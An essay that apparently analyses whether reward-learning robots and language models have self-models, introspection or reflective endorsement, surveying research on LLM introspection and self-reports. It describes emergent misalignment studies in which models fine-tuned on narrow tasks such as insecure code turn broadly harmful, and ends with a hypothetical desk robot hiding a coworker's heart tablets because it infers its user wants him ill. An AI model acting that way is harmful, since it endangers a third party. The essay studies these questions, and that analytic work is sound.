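Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent performs better when it models one of its own internal states. Their chronic version casts doubt on this explanation. In that version, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the signal carries no information about pain. The probability of pain starts at 0.777 and stays at about 0.78 whatever happens. The most successful of these three agents therefore subtracts a nearly constant amount from its reward, as Petrowski and Gašić themselves note. A permanent slight dissatisfaction may be enough to keep an agent exploring, and it does not require the agent to learn anything about itself.

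It is also unclear what the gridworld agent could get wrong when it infers whether it is in pain. The labour-market agent has a real level of skill, so its self-esteem can be too high or too low. The gridworld agent has a happiness score and a probability of pain, but "pain" is only a hypothesis in its model, and the agent has no separate pain state that could make the probability inaccurate.

### Beliefs about the parameters of beliefs

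In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) give a definition in which the agent does assign probabilities to its own beliefs. They use "particle" to mean anything with a boundary that all interaction between its inside and outside must pass through. A particle is cognitive if its internal states encode a probability distribution over what is outside. It is metacognitive if some of its internal states encode a probability distribution over other internal states that encode beliefs about the outside. Since a few parameters, such as a mean and a precision, fully describe a simple distribution, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa count a belief about those parameters as a belief about a belief.

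The ordinary desk robot does not meet this definition, because it stores p = 0.8 but has no probability distribution over p. Suppose an engineer adds a second module that cannot read p. If this module infers, only from traces of the first module's activity such as how fast the arm moves, that p is above 2/3 with probability 0.9, then the robot has a metacognitive belief.

The second module's metacognition is passive if it can only observe, and active if it can also change the first module's parameters, for example by making that module rely less on the camera. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call such interventions mental actions and use them to model attention.

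Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's main argument concerns the sense of agency. They consider a fish that seems to search for food but believes it is being propelled through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. The fish has beliefs about its movements and surroundings but none about its own internal states, so it cannot represent that those states cause its movements. A higher level that has beliefs about the internal states can represent this link. They identify the sense of agency with a joint distribution over internal states and actions, and measure its strength by how much the two depend on each other under that distribution.

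They also conjecture that self-representation has a limit. Each further level of beliefs adds complexity, so the levels must stop somewhere. The innermost level (the "cognitive core") holds beliefs, but no beliefs are about it.

All of this is theoretical, and Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave the exact conditions under which such particles exist to future work. Their definition also leaves Perry's problem open. They point out that the lower level is external from the inner particle's point of view. The desk robot's second module makes inferences about the first module's belief without treating that belief as its own, just as the researcher behind the glass makes inferences about the whole robot's beliefs. We can call this self-representation, but only because the engineer put both modules in the same machine.

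### Environments that respond to what the agent would do

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) take a behavioural approach, calling an agent self-reflective if it acts partly by considering its own hypothetical behaviour. They measure this with environments that simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would do in situations that have not arisen.

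In the Tempting Button environment, a room contains a button 25 per cent of the time. The agent earns 1 point for pressing the button and loses 1 for not pressing it. When there is no button, the environment determines whether the agent would have pressed one, and deducts 1 point if so and awards 1 if not. An agent that always presses averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and an agent that never presses averages +0.5. Pressing is the better move in every room that has a button, so an agent that does not consider its own policy has no obvious way to discover why it loses points in the empty rooms. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50.

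Alexander and colleagues argue that doing well on average across many such environments requires self-reflection, but their results do not yet support this. They tested agents on 25 environments and their opposites, in which all the rewards are reversed. A trivial agent scored highest (0.76) by taking the first available action it had not yet been punished for in response to the same observation. The best standard algorithm scored 0.61. They reasonably attribute the trivial agent's success to the collection's lack of sophistication, but this means that a high score on the collection is poor evidence of self-reflection.

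They also tested a modification called the reality check. The modified agent compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken, and if it finds a mismatch, it repeats one fixed action from then on. This raised the scores of all four standard algorithms, in one case from 0.07 to 0.33. But a mismatch can occur only inside a simulation, so in any environment that responds only to what really happens, the modified agent behaves exactly like the original. The change makes the agent's hypothetical behaviour simpler for the environment to react to, but it gives the learning component no more information about itself.

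*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes a related design for video games, which penalises a computer-controlled character for acting differently from how it would act if the player were invisible. To help the character learn to avoid the penalty, Alexander and Pedersen put a wrapper around its learning program. The wrapper removes the player from the scene, computes what the program would do, and adds that action to the program's observations. They prove that the environment could add the same information instead, without changing any action or reward.

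The program receives its own hypothetical action as one more item in the scene, as Perry sees his own reflection in the mirror. It can learn to match the item without representing where it came from. This is true even if the wrapper and the program together make up an agent that consults itself. Alexander and Pedersen regard the wrapper as a limited form of self-reflection.

### Why the robot is missing from its own model

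The assistance-game robot lacks even this much because of how agents are standardly defined in mathematics. In the usual definitions, as Alexander and colleagues set them out, an agent is a function that takes a history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action. An environment is a function that takes the same kind of history and returns the next observation and reward. The agent and environment exchange outputs, but neither contains the other.

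In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare an agent of this kind to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controls. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, it is made of parts that can break or change, and it cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the model would have to include the agent's own mind.

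A real desk robot is embedded in its environment, but an assistance game describes it as if it were the player outside. The state s may include the position of the robot's arm or the charge in its battery, so the robot can represent its body. But its prior, its posterior and the calculation that picks its action are not part of s or θ. If someone spills coffee on the memory chip and the stored 0.8 becomes 0.3, no state in the robot's model represents this change.

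The more sophisticated of the two block-building robots in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's study comes closer to having a model of itself, because it reasons about a robot's beliefs. But those are the beliefs of a simpler robot that the person has in mind. The more sophisticated robot updates its own beliefs differently, so it is modelling something like a less capable robot of the same kind.

### Extending the desk robot

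We can add what is missing one variable at a time and judge the results by a criterion from *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* by Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025). They study cognitive architectures, which are general designs for human-like minds, and propose that metacognition is reasoning over explicit representations of one's own cognitive capabilities and processes. The agent keeps these representations in working memory along with everything else and reasons about them with its ordinary methods. In one example, a robot puts leftovers away one by one, and its instructor tells it to improve. The robot recalls a record of what it did, notices that it kept closing and reopening the refrigerator door, and learns to stop.

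**Sensor errors.** The first variable is whether the camera works. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a fault, and a faulty camera reports "draft" half the time whatever is in the bin. A report of a draft used to raise the probability that the woman wants her desk cleared from 0.5 to 0.8, but now raises it only to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The robot can test the camera by holding up a sheet it knows is a shopping list. A working camera always identifies the sheet correctly and a faulty one does so half the time, so a correct answer lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.11 and raises the probability that she wants her desk cleared from 0.74 to about 0.77.

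Zhang and colleagues could call this metacognition, because the robot is learning about one of its own capabilities. Laird and colleagues could agree, since they count perception as part of cognition. The robot also has a self-model in a weak sense, since it represents part of its own workings and uses the result. But the numbers would be the same if the images came from the building's ceiling camera, so the variable is about the robot only because this camera is part of the robot.

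Setting the camera aside, suppose the robot doesn't know where its starting figure of 0.5 came from. It was either the result of a survey of this building or a placeholder that nobody replaced, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. If it was a placeholder, the best available figure is 0.2, from records of other buildings. The robot's effective prior is therefore 0.35, and seeing the draft raises it to about 0.68. Later the robot finds a note in its own configuration file that says "placeholder", and the figure drops to 0.5. Nothing about the woman has changed, but the robot has learned how it came to believe what it did.

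This is a stronger case than the camera, because the variable concerns the robot's beliefs and their history. It fits Laird and colleagues' criterion if the robot explicitly represents where the figure came from. It does not quite fit Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's, because the robot still has no probability distribution over its current p. And if the note did not exist and no other evidence could arrive, the robot could replace the whole arrangement with a fixed prior of 0.35 and act exactly as before. The new variable has a prior of its own, too, the even split between survey and placeholder, and the robot does not ask where that came from. (How such doubts alter an agent's behaviour is a separate matter.)

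The last variable, the **decision rule**, stands for how the robot chooses. Suppose the woman runs a copy of the robot's program before she goes home and locks her office if the copy would throw away a passport. There is no passport on her desk tonight. An ordinary desk robot sees only that the door is sometimes locked. A robot that represents its own rule ("I clear anything when p is above 2/3") can work out that the rule would throw away a passport, and so predict that the door will be locked.

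At this step the robot is self-reflective by Alexander and colleagues' standard, because it acts on what it would do in a situation that has not arisen. It also clearly meets Laird and colleagues' standard, and it has part of what Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require for a sense of agency, since it represents how its actions depend on its internal states. The representation has to be simplified. If the rule consulted a complete model of itself, that model would have to contain another model, and so on without end. Alexander and Pedersen's wrapper avoids this because, once it has erased the player, it has nothing left to erase and does not call itself again.

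Perry's requirement applies at every step. The robot must treat the camera as the source of the images it receives, the configuration file as the origin of the prior it uses, and the rule as the one it is about to follow. If it reads unit 8's file by mistake and adjusts its own prior to match, it still has a self-model, but a false one. Lewis discusses a comparable case in which a madman named Heimson believes he is the philosopher David Hume, and so ascribes to himself a property that only Hume has.

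None of the three variables depends on uncertainty about the objective. An engineer could install all of them in a robot that already knows for certain what the woman wants, and that robot would have a model of itself. The original desk robot is uncertain about its reward but has no model of itself. Resolving that uncertainty requires a self-model only in special designs, such as the pair of robots in identical offices, where the robot has to work out which machine it is before it can know whose wishes to serve.

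## Is learning one's objective from evidence a kind of introspection?

A person can know she is hungry without a model of how hunger arises in her. If the desk robot came to know its objective in a similar way, it could count as introspecting even though it has no model of itself.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. You know whether you are hungry without observing yourself, whereas other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Many philosophers regard this asymmetry as a hallmark of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) names immediacy as the other hallmark in traditional accounts, meaning that a person's access to her own mental state does not go through anything outside her mind.

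An assistance game does give one player privileged access to θ, but that player is the human. The robot has to work θ out from what she does, which puts it in the position of someone judging from a hungry person's face. So if introspection requires privileged access, a robot that learns θ is not introspecting. (This argument applies the philosophers' notion to assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss introspection.)

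### People who infer what they want

The argument depends on the assumption that people know their own desires in a way that others cannot, which several psychologists and philosophers deny. According to psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed around 1970, a person whose inner cues are weak learns her own attitudes much as an observer would, from her behavior and its circumstances. If asked whether she likes brown bread, she may reason that she must, because she is always eating it.

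Carruthers holds that people use the same faculty to read their own minds and other people's. They have more evidence in their own case, such as inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. The philosophers Krista Lawlor and Quassim Cassam argue that inference has a role in knowing one's own desires. In an example of Lawlor's, a mother wonders whether she wants another child. She notices how she lingers over her son's old baby clothes, and infers from reactions like this that she wants another.

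If these views are right, the robot's reliance on inference doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since people also infer what they want from evidence. But the mother in Lawlor's example is looking for a desire of her own. If she studied her husband's reactions to find out whether he wanted another child, she would use the same method but learn about him. On Carruthers's theory, a single faculty interprets both our own minds and other people's, and the desk robot only interprets someone else's. Inferential accounts therefore remove an objection to calling reward learning self-knowledge, but they don't give us a reason to call it that.

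A robot could have self-knowledge by these accounts. Suppose it knows that it clears the woman's desk only when the probability it assigns to her wanting this is above 2/3, but it cannot read its stored probabilities. It watches a recording of itself clearing her desk yesterday and infers that its probability must have been above 2/3. This is the brown-bread inference, and it is about the robot's own state of mind. A robot that could still read its stored probability would learn nothing new about the woman from the recording. If it treated its own clearing as extra evidence of what she wants, it would count the draft in the bin twice.

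Inferential accounts also cast doubt on the assistance game's assumption that the human simply observes what she wants. The mother in Lawlor's example has to infer what she wants, so she is more like the person in the assistive bandit model, who has to learn what she likes, though even that person has privileged access to her own rewards.

### Looking outward

A different account of self-knowledge seems more favourable to the robot. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war considers the same facts as someone who wants to know whether there will be one, and does not search her own mind. Alex Byrne developed this idea into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if p, believe that you believe that p. Philosophers call such accounts transparency views, because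 a person answers a question about her own belief by answering a question about the world.

On a transparency view, the robot could be introspecting even though it only looks at the woman and her desk, because people also learn their own beliefs by looking outward. But Byrne's rule also requires a person who decides that there will be a war to conclude that she believes there will be one. Until she does, she has formed an opinion only about war, and the desk robot doesn't get past this stage. If looking outward were enough, a weather forecaster would be introspecting whenever she studied a chart.

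An engineer could add the missing step from the robot's belief about her to a belief about its own credence, but what she wants would still be a fact about her.

Byrne has a rule for desires as well, which is roughly that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. With the same payoffs as in the off-switch example, the robot at 0.8 expects more from clearing the desk than from doing nothing. If it has the concept of wanting, it can conclude "I want to clear the desk". This would be knowledge of the robot's own current aim, and it would be correct even if she wanted the desk left alone, because the robot's aim depends on its posterior. So a transparency view gives the robot a way to know what it is now inclined to do, which can differ from what the true θ recommends. (Richard Moran's version of transparency, on which a person can settle what she wants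 by making up her mind, raises the further question of endorsement.)

### Definitions of introspection for AI

Researchers who study large language models have proposed definitions of introspection that do not depend on settling how people know themselves. Comșa and Shanahan offer a definition they call lightweight, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They compare this with accounts in which people apply their theory of other minds to themselves.

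The definition excludes some impressive-looking reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute the description to imitation of human writers. But they accept a report about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. This report was causally linked to the temperature, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgement.

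*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can report accurately that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading she relies on, but intuitively she has not introspected. Song and colleagues propose that introspection in AI is a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is practical. If an outsider could learn the same thing with no more computation, asking the model would be no better than using an external evaluator.

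Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. The report must also come from a metarepresentation, meaning a representation of one of the model's own first-order representations. They compare an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, with a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Even if the rule were always right, that would not show that the system represented its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for metarepresentation, and that inferential accounts like Carruthers's are easier to satisfy.

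None of these three papers considers reward learning, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to two things the desk robot might do: estimate θ, and display "My credence that θ is 1 is 0.8" when someone asks.

| Definition | Estimating θ | Displaying its credence |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight (Comșa and Shanahan) | No, because θ is not an internal state of the robot | Yes |
| Privileged access (Song and colleagues) | No, for the same reason, and outsiders can do the same calculation | Depends on the size of the problem |
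| Metarepresentation (Singh and colleagues) | No | No, if the program only copies a number to the screen |

For Song and colleagues, the answer depends on the size of the problem, because the robot only has to look up its credence, while the researcher behind the glass has to recalculate it. With two hypotheses about a desk, the recalculation is one line of arithmetic, but with as many possible reward parameters as in *AssistanceZero*, it could take much more computation than the robot's lookup. Song and colleagues are willing to exclude states that are too low-level, such as the value of a single neuron, but the robot's credence is harder to exclude on that ground because it determines what the robot does. Singh and colleagues would object that the display is only a relay. The definitions agree about θ itself, because each requires the system to learn about its own states.

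### Models that report their own preferences

Language models have internal states that resemble objectives, and researchers can change those states and then ask the models about them. Researchers usually change the states by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without describing it to them, and the models could then describe it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. They trained one model to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get someone to say a particular word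 without saying the word itself. They then asked the models direct questions, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. They classified 100 per cent of the answers as self-aware for risk, 82 per cent for code, and 72 and 68 per cent for the two target words in the game.

They also found that adding just one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text, produced nearly the same rates of self-aware answers. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and a vector from one setting had little effect in the other. A general faculty of self-examination is therefore an unlikely explanation. A single push towards risk might make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, without the model consulting its choices or whatever produces them.

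Even so, such reports can change when the model changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes it harmful much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to make them misaligned, then fine-tuned them again to reverse the effect. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

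Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail than a general tendency. They invented 100 agents, each of whom repeatedly made one type of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes. Each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, a condo that scored 0.5 for light and 0.9 for height would get 40 − 36 = 4 from those two attributes. One that scored 0.3 and 0.1 would get 24 − 4 = 20. All else being equal, he would choose the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

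Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. The experiment then had three parts:

- The models made 50 new choices for each agent. A logistic regression, which estimates how much each attribute affects a choice, recovered the weights that the models were really using. These correlated with the agents' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
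- In separate conversations, where they could not see any of their choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50.
- The original models, without the fine-tuning, answered the same questions. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos could not explain the result.

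A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents outside those examples. Plunkett and colleagues mention that the best correlation found in people who report their own weights is about 0.80.

These good results do not show how the models arrived at their answers, and Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. Learning the weights may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to state them. Singh and colleagues describe this as retrieving a stored fact about oneself rather than monitoring a decision while making it. They add that an outsider can also estimate the weights by sampling enough of the model's choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

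In a related 2024 experiment, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its own answers better than another model could. This is evidence of privileged access, but the model may have worked out its answer internally and then read off the property that the question asked about. Singh and colleagues do not count such self-simulation as second-order, because the model needs only the answer, not a representation of how it produced that answer.

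### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues tested whether models know their own temperature in the way Comșa and Shanahan's example suggests. They ran four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. In some prompts the researchers asked for a factual sentence, and in others for a "crazy" one.

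Whatever the temperature was, the models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. Song and colleagues then gave all four models sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. The model that had written a sentence was no more accurate than the other models, and neither did better than chance.

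The model guesses its own temperature, which is a fact about itself, from text that anyone can read. The desk robot also relies on evidence that anyone can see, but its conclusion is about someone else. The comparison suggests two separate tests for introspection, one for what the system learns about and one for how it learns it. Guessing the temperature passes only the first test, and reward learning in an assistance game passes neither.

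### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, sets four requirements for an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must not pass through text the model has already produced, a condition meant to stop the model from getting the answer from its own text. Finally, the report must come from an internal representation of the state, and not just translate the state into words. The desk robot's display of 0.8 would meet every requirement except the last.

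For the experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the concept. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success only if it reported a detection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

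Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective strength and injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

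Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to knowing one's own aims. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's previous answer, and the model later said the word had been an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier internal states to decide whether it meant to say something. If so, it has some access to an intention it already had, though here the experimenter had planted the intention.

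Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and says he has not directly demonstrated the metacognitive representation his definition requires. His evidence for it is indirect. An impulse to say "bread" could make a model say "bread", but to report noticing an unexpected thought, the model seems to need to also register the impulse.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect something but doubt that they identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent trials at the most sensitive layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The rest also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected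 concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested the effect of writing the concept word into the conversation as if it were the model's own output. This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, so naming and detection seem to be separate abilities. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

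Lederman and Mahowald's control questions are a reason for caution even about detection. At many layers, injecting a thought made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At a layer where its answers about itself stood out, Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials at one setting. Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless think the effect is real at such layers, because Qwen made the false claims less often there than it claimed to detect a thought.

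Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detected only the unusual state would give the same answers. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", but they also frequently called the obsession trials injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt was responsible, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

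This is a strong objection to treating success in the two-way test as proof that a model monitors its own activations. It does not show that Claude would fail the three-way test, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the model Lindsey used. They think developers could probably train models to pass it, but say that passing would still not prove metarepresentation, since a model might have learned to recognise some sign of an injection.

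### An aim already held and an aim still to be learned

If GPT-4o reports that it gives ceiling height a large positive weight but consistently chooses condos with low ceilings, its choices show that the report is wrong. Further training could change the weight and make a different report correct. The desk robot's estimate of θ is different because it is about her wishes. The robot's habit of clearing the desk every evening is not evidence that she wants it cleared, and retraining the robot would not change what she wants. The language models may be describing a disposition they already have, while the robot is trying to find a target it has yet to adopt.

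Plunkett and colleagues' experiment has something in common with reward learning. The models saw only Macbeth's choices and learned weights close to his from them. When a model then reports a weight for natural light, the report could be about the model or about Macbeth. If Macbeth's weight is 80 and the model has learned to use 60, a report of 60 would be correct for the model and a report of 80 would be correct for Macbeth. Because the two sets of weights were so similar overall, a correlation of about 0.5 between the reports and the weights the models used does not show which set they were reporting. The later training used Macbeth's weights as the correct answers, so it would have rewarded a report of 80.

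Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new agents whose choices had not appeared in the training data. These agents had no hidden weights to discover, so the reports could be checked only against the weights the models were using. After training in self-report, the correlation between the reported weights and those in use rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is better evidence that the models know about themselves, although common sense about what people like could shape both the choices and the reports.

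Aoki and colleagues designed a task in which learning the objective would require introspection, although their study was about whether models can control their own activations, not about reward learning. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without saying what the score measured. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a quality such as positive sentiment in the model's activations. Since the visible text stayed the same, the model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. Someone who saw only the conversation could not work out which quality the probe measured.

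The unknown objective in Aoki and colleagues' game is about the agent itself. The desk robot can learn what the woman wants by watching her, but a model in this game would have to discover which of its own internal states the score rewards. The researchers tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on three sets of sentences, comparing the real score with a reversed score and a random one. In the sentiment test, positivity at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns under all three scores. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and sets of sentences.

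## Is estimating an objective the same as endorsing it?

A person who has found out what she wants can still ask whether to go along with it. The mother in Lawlor's example may conclude that she wants another child and be glad, or she may decide the desire is only nostalgia and refuse to let it guide her. She has learned the same thing about herself in both cases. Reflective endorsement is the further step of deciding whether to stand by the desire. The philosophers who developed the idea were writing about people, so judging a reward learner by it is an application of their views.

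### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this ability in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and it is a second-order volition if the person also wants that desire to be her will. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, because he wants to feel a craving for their drug in order to understand them but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

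Frankfurt compares two men who are addicted to the same drug and always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He can therefore say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own. The other man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire wins. A third kind of addict, the willing addict, is glad of his craving. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a guide to the essay, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he began to lose it.

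A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, weighing one plan against another, but he does not consider whether his desires are worth having. The desk robot fits this description closely. It calculates what clearing the desk is worth under each hypothesis about the woman, but it does not consider whether serving her is a good aim.

In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a man who is even more like the robot. This man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person, although he doesn't know what it is. Frankfurt treats the case as non-standard and doesn't discuss it further. But the admirer's wish is about his own will, while the robot's standing aim is about what happens to the desk. The robot could serve the woman perfectly without sharing any of her desires.

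An engineer could make the robot more like the admirer by adding a representation of its aim and a preference for being moved by that aim. Watson's objection to Frankfurt suggests that this would achieve little. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks why someone could not also be a wanton about his second-order volitions. These are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special authority. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to continue the series. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson also suggests that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well, and a robot with a built-in preference for its own aim would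 be much like them.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby does not place even a small value on doing so. In Watson's view, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they should act on. If he is right, endorsement needs less self-representation than Frankfurt supposed, but it still needs judgements of worth that can conflict with the agent's other motives.

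Watson uses decision theory to explain where such judgements might come from. In a view he traces to Hume, reason works out probabilities and expected values but does not help set the values first assigned to outcomes. In a view he traces to Plato, reason also determines what has value. Reward learning is compatible with Hume's view, although it may look Platonic because the robot revises its ranking of a clear desk and a cluttered one. The robot treats that ranking as an unknown fact about the woman, and on both views reason is used to find out facts.

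### Stepping back from a motive

*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1992) distinguishes explaining why people follow morality from justifying its claims on them. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, wrote that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard grants that this could reasonably explain how moral practices arose, but argues that people who believed it would no longer feel committed to those practices, since nobody would give up what she most wants for a politician's convenience.

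Korsgaard uses the term "reflective endorsement" for a tradition that includes Hume and Mill. Its members explain morality in terms of human nature and then ask whether we have reason to accept moral claims, which they treat as a separate question from whether those claims are true. In Korsgaard's own theory, which follows Kant, a person tests each impulse by stepping back from it and asking whether it gives her a reason to act.

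Suppose the desk robot learns that its makers gave it the aim of serving the woman only because obedient robots sell well. A person who learned something similar about her own loyalties might well reconsider them. But the discovery is not evidence about what the woman wants, so the robot's posterior and behavior stay the same.

Watching oneself is not enough to pass Korsgaard's test. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on her lectures, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to endorse or refuse anything, when it could passively observe the unreflective self. Korsgaard can answer that a person who has stepped back from an urge still has to act, and that giving in to it is now a decision. A module that monitors a robot's aim could be such an observer, correctly reporting the aim for years while the rest of the program went on pursuing it.

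Richard Moran draws a similar contrast in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), between discovering one's attitude and making up one's mind. He uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and estimate from past failures how likely it is to last the night. But the estimate cannot replace the resolution. To make up his mind, he has to think about the reasons for and against gambling. The desk robot is further from making up its mind than a gambler who only estimates, since the attitude it estimates belongs to someone else.

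### When the evidence points to a repugnant θ

The man at the next desk keeps heart tablets in his drawer. Under one of the robot's hypotheses, the woman wants the tablets hidden so that he will fall ill, because he once reported her to their manager. The robot first gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.01. It then makes three independent observations, each ten times as likely if she has this wish as if she doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 0.91. If hiding the tablets is worth 10 when she wants it and −20 when she doesn't, the robot expects a value of 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = 7.3, so it hides them.

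A human assistant could see the same evidence, assign the same 0.91 probability to the cruel θ, and refuse. Her refusal does not depend on doubt about what the woman wants, and she would refuse even more firmly if she were certain. She can think "this is what my employer wants, and I won't do it". The robot can represent only the first half of that thought. It can only estimate whether the cruel θ is the true parameter, and given the evidence, it probably is.

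Watson argues that a person can reject one set of ends and principles only from the standpoint of another set that she accepts. The assistant has such a standpoint, because she cares about the man and has views about what an employer may ask of her. The robot's only motive is to serve θ, so it has no standpoint from which to reject θ. Watson thinks that animals, too, have a single source of motivation, appetite, and so cannot be torn between what they want and what they value.

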